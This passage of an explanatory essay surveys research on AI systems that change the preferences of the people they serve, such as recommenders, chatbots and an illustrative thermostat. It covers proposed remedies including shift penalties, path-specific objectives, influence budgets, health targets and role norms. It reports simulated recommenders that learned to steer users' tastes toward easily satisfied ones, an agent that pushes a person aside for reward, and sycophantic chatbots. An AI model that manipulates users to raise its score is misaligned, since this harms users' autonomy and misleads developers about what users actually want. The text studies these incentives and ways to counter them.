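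They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, that repeatedly consulted an "authority" that drew its opinions from the agents. On one topic, the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held the same view. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the range of concepts in users' messages fell abruptly and stayed lower after some new versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose over time. These drops fit the hypothesis, but they may also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or tasks.

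The same double counting could happen with preferences, although the mathematical model is about beliefs that can be true or false, and most preferences are neither. If a company retrains a chatbot on the preferences of people who have been using it, the company may treat their approval as independent support for what the chatbot was already doing, even though the chatbot may have influenced that approval.

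#### When social norms change

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study personal assistants that do update, but with a delay. Their model represents a user's values as a point V, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions as E. In its simplest form, leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, each step changes the first two as follows:

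change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from society at rate w, and the assistant learns from the user at rate λ. The assistant also pulls the user toward its picture of her, which is always somewhat out of date, with strength α. If society's norms drift at a steady speed v, the user's values trail behind by

v × (α + λ) / (λw)

With the default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), the lag is twice as long with the assistant as without it. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the lag would be only 20% longer than without it. A stronger pull always lengthens the lag in this model, so Tomašev and colleagues conclude that any fixed strength above zero adds lag.

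The same happens after a sudden change in norms. They describe strongly influenced users as trapped in their old values. In the simple equations above, however, the gap always closes eventually, so lock-in here means a long delay. At the default learning rates, closing nearly two-thirds of the remaining gap takes about 20 steps without an assistant, 46 with α at 0.1, and 128 with α at 0.5.

Society's norms also depend on what people value, so norms can change more slowly when users' values do. In an extended version of the model, institutions move toward the population's average values at some rate. If that rate equals w, norms change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. Adding assistants with α equal to λ reduces the speed from a half to a third of what those pressures alone would produce.

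These results follow from the assumption that an assistant fitted to someone's past values draws her back toward them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that it could also be called AI influence. An assistant that carried out requests faithfully without affecting its user's opinions would have an α of zero and cause no lag in her values. Experiments show that chatbots can influence people, but not that chatbots generally pull people back toward their earlier views.

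The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant weakens its influence on the user when her values are far from E and restores it once they have caught up. In simulations, this lets users move away from their old values after a sudden change, and it works better if the assistant also learns faster during the transition. But the assistant can measure the distance only if somebody has specified E. This is the same difficulty that privileged reward has, with society's current norms in place of θ*.

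Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats every change in norms as one that people should follow. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that held its users to their earlier values might benefit them, but this would count as harm in the model.

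## Limits on influence and targets other than preferences

None of the eight targets was safe to maximize in the thermostat example. A designer could still have the system satisfy a preference but limit how it may change that preference, or could have it pursue something else, such as people's health or the standards of a particular job. Either way, somebody has to decide which changes or outcomes are good for people, so both approaches can be criticized as paternalistic, that is, as overriding or steering people for their own good.

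### Penalizing shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a remedy for their simulated recommenders, which had learned to steer users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. It scores each item a user picks three times: by her preferences at that moment, by her preferences at the start, and by the preferences she would have had by then if the recommender had chosen items at random. The system maximizes the total over all steps of

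r(current) + v₁ × r(initial) + v₂ × r(random)

where r is how engaging the item is by each set of preferences, and v₁ and v₂ are weights. A system that changes her tastes may gain on the first term but tends to lose on the other two. The last term works like natural-shifts reward, with random recommendations in place of inaction.

Designers can't observe preferences directly, so they have to estimate them from choices. Carroll and colleagues assumed they knew how a user's choices depend on her preferences at any moment. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each to predict how preferences would change, even with recommenders nobody had deployed. Its predictions were almost as good as those of a method that was given the true rule for how preferences change.

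The table shows how the recommendations scored by each set of preferences when the systems trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

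The penalty worked, but it reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The learned model was also less reliable for the unpenalized system, which manipulated users and so was the one where accuracy mattered most. When they used the model for both training and evaluation, it gave that system a total of 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36, but it still ranked the penalized system higher.

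For a thermostat, the counterpart of random recommendations would be random set-points. Take the controller with k = 1 and an occupant who starts out preferring 22 °C. If all three terms count equally, the room and her preference settle at

(23.5 + m) / 2

where m is the average of the random set-points. If these range from 18 to 30 °C, she ends up at 23.75 °C. If they range from 16 to 26 °C, she ends up at 22.25 °C. For a recommender, the range is the catalog, so on a site full of sensational videos the "natural" tastes would be sensational too. A chatbot has no useful random counterpart. Its developer would have to pick a reference chatbot, collect conversations from several different models, and work out what a thumbs-up shows about a user's preferences.

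One objection is that the penalty is paternalistic because it holds people to their former tastes. Someone who has come to love opera would still get recommendations based partly on what she liked before. Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes, but defend it as caution. A company could let users reset the starting point, but they would then be approving the system's influence after it had already affected them.

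### Removing the incentive but allowing the change

A shift penalty penalizes a system for changing a user's preferences, even as a side effect. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues remove only the system's incentive to change them. These objectives apply to parts of the world that are *delicate*, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, such as a user's preferences.

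In the paper's simplest case, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent pushes him and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the robot scores every plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it is allowed to respond to his position, but it has no reason to pull him out.

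When this method looks more than one step ahead, no experiment can measure the score it needs. Suppose a thermostat is comparing 26 °C with a default of 24 °C. This week's temperature affects both the occupant's preference and next week's energy use, because walls store heat. The score combines the energy use that follows a week at 26 °C with the preference that follows a week at 24 °C, but an office cannot be kept at both temperatures in the same week. Designers therefore have to simulate the result and rely on their assumptions about how preferences develop.

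In the simplest version, the thermostat assumes each week that the occupant's preference will stay the same. With k = 1, it therefore acts like the controller with a one-week horizon, and her preference rises by 0.1 °C a week. After a year she prefers a room 5.2 °C warmer, although the thermostat never had an incentive to change her preference.

A chatbot's designer must also decide what counts as delicate. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, arguing that a system may fairly earn loyalty through good service. That choice is harder to defend for chatbots, because people in one experiment were more inclined to return to a chatbot that told them they were right. The method is less open to the charge of paternalism than a penalty, because it doesn't push people toward any particular preference. It can be too restrained,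 though. If a student's interest in reading counts as delicate, an AI tutor gets no credit for inspiring it.

### Limits on how far preferences may move

A steady drift of this kind calls for a limit on influence, regardless of why the system exerts it. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, includes such a limit as one of five constraints. The system maximizes its best estimate of a person's well-being, using only policies that satisfy all five.

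| Constraint | What it requires | For a thermostat | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among a person's wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a set total | Keep her comfortable within the energy budget she has chosen | Don't feed a writer's craving for praise at the expense of her wish to improve |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she has little wish that things had gone differently | Ask in the fall whether she would rather have had a cooler summer | Ask after some months whether she would rather have had franker answers |
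| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to a baseline | Limit how far her preferred temperature moves | Limit how much her taste for praise grows |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow on average | Display the true temperature | Don't confirm false claims |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the system knows about her preferences, the more it keeps her options open | Keep a manual control that works | Explain the alternatives instead of pushing one |

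Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, but bounded influence could make up for it by limiting how far the person adapts in the first place. This constraint compares her average preference state θ at each step with what it would have been under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ with the system, average θₜ under the baseline)

Here d is a measure of distance. The constraint sets a total budget, B, and a cap, δ_max:

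Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

If the set-point and the occupant's preference both drift up by 0.1 °C a week, and the baseline is that her preference stays at 22 °C, then Δ(t) is 0.1 × t. After T weeks, the drift has used 0.05 × T × (T + 1) degree-weeks of the budget.

| Weeks | Distance from baseline | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 °C | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 °C | 5.5 |
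| 20 | 2.0 °C | 21 |
| 52 | 5.2 °C | 137.8 |

A budget of 20 would therefore run out in the twentieth week. The total grows roughly with the square of time because each week's distance includes all the earlier drift.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula applies it to the total distance from the baseline. With a cap of 0.1 °C, the drift passes in the first week and fails in the second, although it hasn't sped up. With a cap of 1 °C, a jump of a full degree in one week would pass. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in Δ from one week to the next. The drift would then always stay within a cap of 0.1 °C, so only the budget would stop it.

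The choice of baseline matters even more. Over ten weeks, the drift uses 5.5 degree-weeks against a constant preference, but none against a seasonal schedule that raises the temperature at the same rate. If the baseline is switching the cooling off, which would leave the room at 30 °C, the drift uses 45.9 degree-weeks, and a controller that held her preference at exactly 22 °C would use 51.4. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor.

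The choice of distance measure is just as open. For preferences nobody can observe, they suggest comparing how people would act in some fixed situation. If the ideal temperature in the invented worker's personal comfort model rises from 23 °C to 24 °C, the chance that she wants more warmth goes from 12% to 27% in a room at 23 °C, but only from 95% to 98% in a room at 18 °C. The same shift therefore looks large or negligible depending on the room temperature the designer chooses. The formula also compares averages, so it could show no influence for a recommender that was equally likely to push a user far to the left or far to the right.

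*Constructive Alignment* reports no experiment and leaves others to choose the budget, cap, baseline and distance measure. For a chatbot, there is no unit comparable to a degree of temperature, so these choices would largely determine what the constraint permits.

The constraint also treats good and bad changes alike. The same cap could limit a chatbot that is helping a smoker quit at her request and one that is encouraging her to smoke. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction, and that a system may then have to intervene. This is the standard argument for paternalism, and it is easier to accept when the person has asked for help. A developer could therefore let users raise their own limit in advance, for a stated purpose.

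### Health as a target

With all these limits, the main measure of a room is still whether its occupant likes it. In southern China, where rooms are typically 8 to 14 °C in winter, most lifelong residents said they were comfortable, so a controller that followed their votes might leave the heating off.

In its *Housing and Health Guidelines*, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) strongly recommends that homes be warm enough to protect people from the cold, and proposes 18 °C as a safe temperature for the general population. All six housing studies of blood pressure that it reviewed found higher readings at lower temperatures. In one Scottish study, the odds of high blood pressure were nearly five times as high in homes below 16 °C. In a British study, blood pressure fell by 0.5 mmHg for every extra degree. If that rate held over the whole range, warming a room from 11 to 18 °C would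 lower blood pressure by 3.5 mmHg.

The evidence for 18 °C itself is weaker. *How Cold Is Too Cold?* (Ade, 2022) argues that nothing supports this minimum and that policies based on it cause vulnerable people needless distress. The WHO itself says that the evidence can't establish the temperature at which harm begins. Its reviewers chose to test 18 °C because an earlier WHO group had found no demonstrable risk between 18 and 24 °C. They asked whether people were less healthy below 18 °C, so their review can't show whether 17 or 19 °C would be a better limit. But the case for warming an 11 °C bedroom doesn't depend on the exact limit.

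Good health may also require less comfort than people would choose. The physiologist Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt, who used to lead a research group at Maastricht University, gave a BUILD UP interview titled *I think the effect of variable indoor temperatures on health is undervalued*. In one of his group's experiments, ten days of exposure to 14–15 °C improved insulin sensitivity (how strongly the body responds to the hormone that controls blood sugar) by 43% in people with type 2 diabetes, about as much as long-term exercise training.

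The same group did not see this result in milder cold. In *Metabolic responses to mild cold acclimation in type 2 diabetes patients*, Remie, Moonen and colleagues (2021) exposed nine patients to 16–17 °C and took care to prevent shivering. The patients' insulin sensitivity did not improve. Genes involved in muscle contraction had become more active in the first experiment but not in this one, so Remie and colleagues suggest that the muscles have to do some work for insulin sensitivity to improve. Comparing two small groups is weak evidence, but the benefit may require the kind of cold that a comfort controller would eliminate. The patients also found the room no more comfortable on the tenth day than on the third. The review *Cold exposure and metabolic health* reports limited evidence that cold changes people's weight, probably because they eat more to make up for the energy they burn.

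Health, like comfort, is therefore not a single quantity. The cold that improved patients' response to insulin was well below the WHO's 18 °C minimum, in the range where blood pressure tends to be higher. For a thermostat to maximize health, somebody would have to weigh such effects for each occupant. It is more practical to set a minimum temperature and have the controller optimize for comfort above it. The minimum would still have to depend on who lives there, because the WHO says older people, children and the chronically ill may need more than 18 °C.

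A thermostat that refused to go below 18 °C would be paternalistic, and it could harm a pensioner who had turned down the heating to pay for food. The WHO largely avoids this problem by asking governments to support insulation and make energy affordable. The pensioner could then afford to heat her home to 18 °C but still choose 16 °C.

A chatbot with a health target would have to track something like sleep or symptoms of depression for months, although most users come to it for other reasons. A health target prevents a system from scoring well merely because people have got used to bad conditions, but the system can still change what they want and has an incentive to do so. For example, flattery alone would no longer raise the chatbot's score, but making people want to exercise would.

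### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with norms for their role instead of with preferences, and that developers already do this more than they admit. When a company pays people to compare chatbot answers, it usually asks which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would enjoy. Their choices are then evidence of how well the answers meet a standard. An ordinary user, by contrast, may give a thumbs-up for any reason.

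One proposed ideal for general-purpose chatbots is a good assistant that admits it may not know what a person wants. It helps the person understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better, and lets their values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also refuses to harm others. To apply this ideal to sycophancy, a developer could describe what good feedback on a short story includes, such as the story's main weakness, and have raters judge answers against that description.

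A thermostat has a simpler role, but it often serves many people. Workers and managers could agree that the office will stay between 22 and 26 °C, that the display will be accurate, and that nobody will raise the set-point by more than half a degree a week without notice. Averaging their votes on temperature could leave a worker with poor circulation cold every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a procedure can instead give priority to the people a decision affects most, who also tend to know most about its effects.

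In their view, negotiating norms with everyone affected should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and it doesn't require any company to be impartially benevolent. Where people can't agree, they could use separate systems if these do little harm to others. Systems could also follow norms that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, but this gives whoever imagines the negotiation a lot of discretion. The systems can also influence the norms that govern them. Workers used to 22 °C may negotiate for 22 °C, and people used to agreeable chatbots may write a standard that calls for agreement.

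Refusing to help someone hurt another person isn't paternalism. A novelist who asks a chatbot for nothing but praise is a harder case, because she bears most of the harm herself. Respect for her autonomy, which is part of the ideal, favors doing as she asks, as long as the chatbot tells her it is leaving out its criticisms.

### Giving people the controls

Autonomy is also the main argument for letting people make more of the choices themselves. Hellwig, Teli and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines to bridge the gap between adaptive thermal comfort theory and building design*, want architects to plan from the start for what occupants can do to restore their comfort. When a room becomes too warm or too cold, the body first adjusts blood flow to the skin. Discomfort then prompts the person to act, normally before she starts to sweat or shiver. Their procedure lists every action people could take,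 such as changing clothes, adjusting the room or moving to another one, then keeps those that suit the local climate and the building. Managers also have to allow these actions, for example by letting occupants open the windows.

A control's speed matters because people sense that an adjustment has worked when their skin temperature starts to change in the right direction. Hellwig and colleagues warn that low-temperature heating and cooling systems respond slowly, so a fan or small heater gives a clearer sense of control. The chatbot equivalent would be a candor setting that visibly changes the next answer.

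Personal controls have a small measured effect on comfort, but they can also avoid the incentive to change people's preferences, because a fan with an ordinary switch isn't optimizing a score. The incentive could return if a company recorded how people used their fans and trained a controller to reduce the number of adjustments. For the same reason, a chatbot's developer should not reward it for getting users to lower its candor setting.

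Personal devices might also keep people comfortable while preserving the possible benefits of a cooler room. *The effects of a novel personal comfort system on thermal comfort, physiology* tested one such device at temperatures including 17 °C. In most cases, using it did not change how much energy people burned. Without it, people burned less energy at 17 °C than at 23 °C, perhaps because they moved less and the cold sessions took place in the morning. The study therefore didn't show the expected rise in metabolism in the cooler room.

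Personal control seems the least paternalistic of these proposals, but whoever designs the controls still chooses the range and the default. Personal control can also be part of an attempt to change people. Rissetto found that personal ceiling fans can keep people comfortable in warm rooms with little energy, and suggested that control and messages appealing to people's sense of duty could "shape more resilient occupants". An employer who installs the fans for this purpose should tell employees.

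Giving users control over the settings does not undo earlier adaptation either. A pensioner who no longer minds 15 °C may keep the heating there even after her bills fall, and a chatbot user who is used to praise may choose the lowest setting for candor. They can choose better if they have tried the alternatives. A landlord could pay for two weeks of heating at 18 °C, and a chatbot could occasionally offer a candid answer beside the agreeable one without changing the user's settings.
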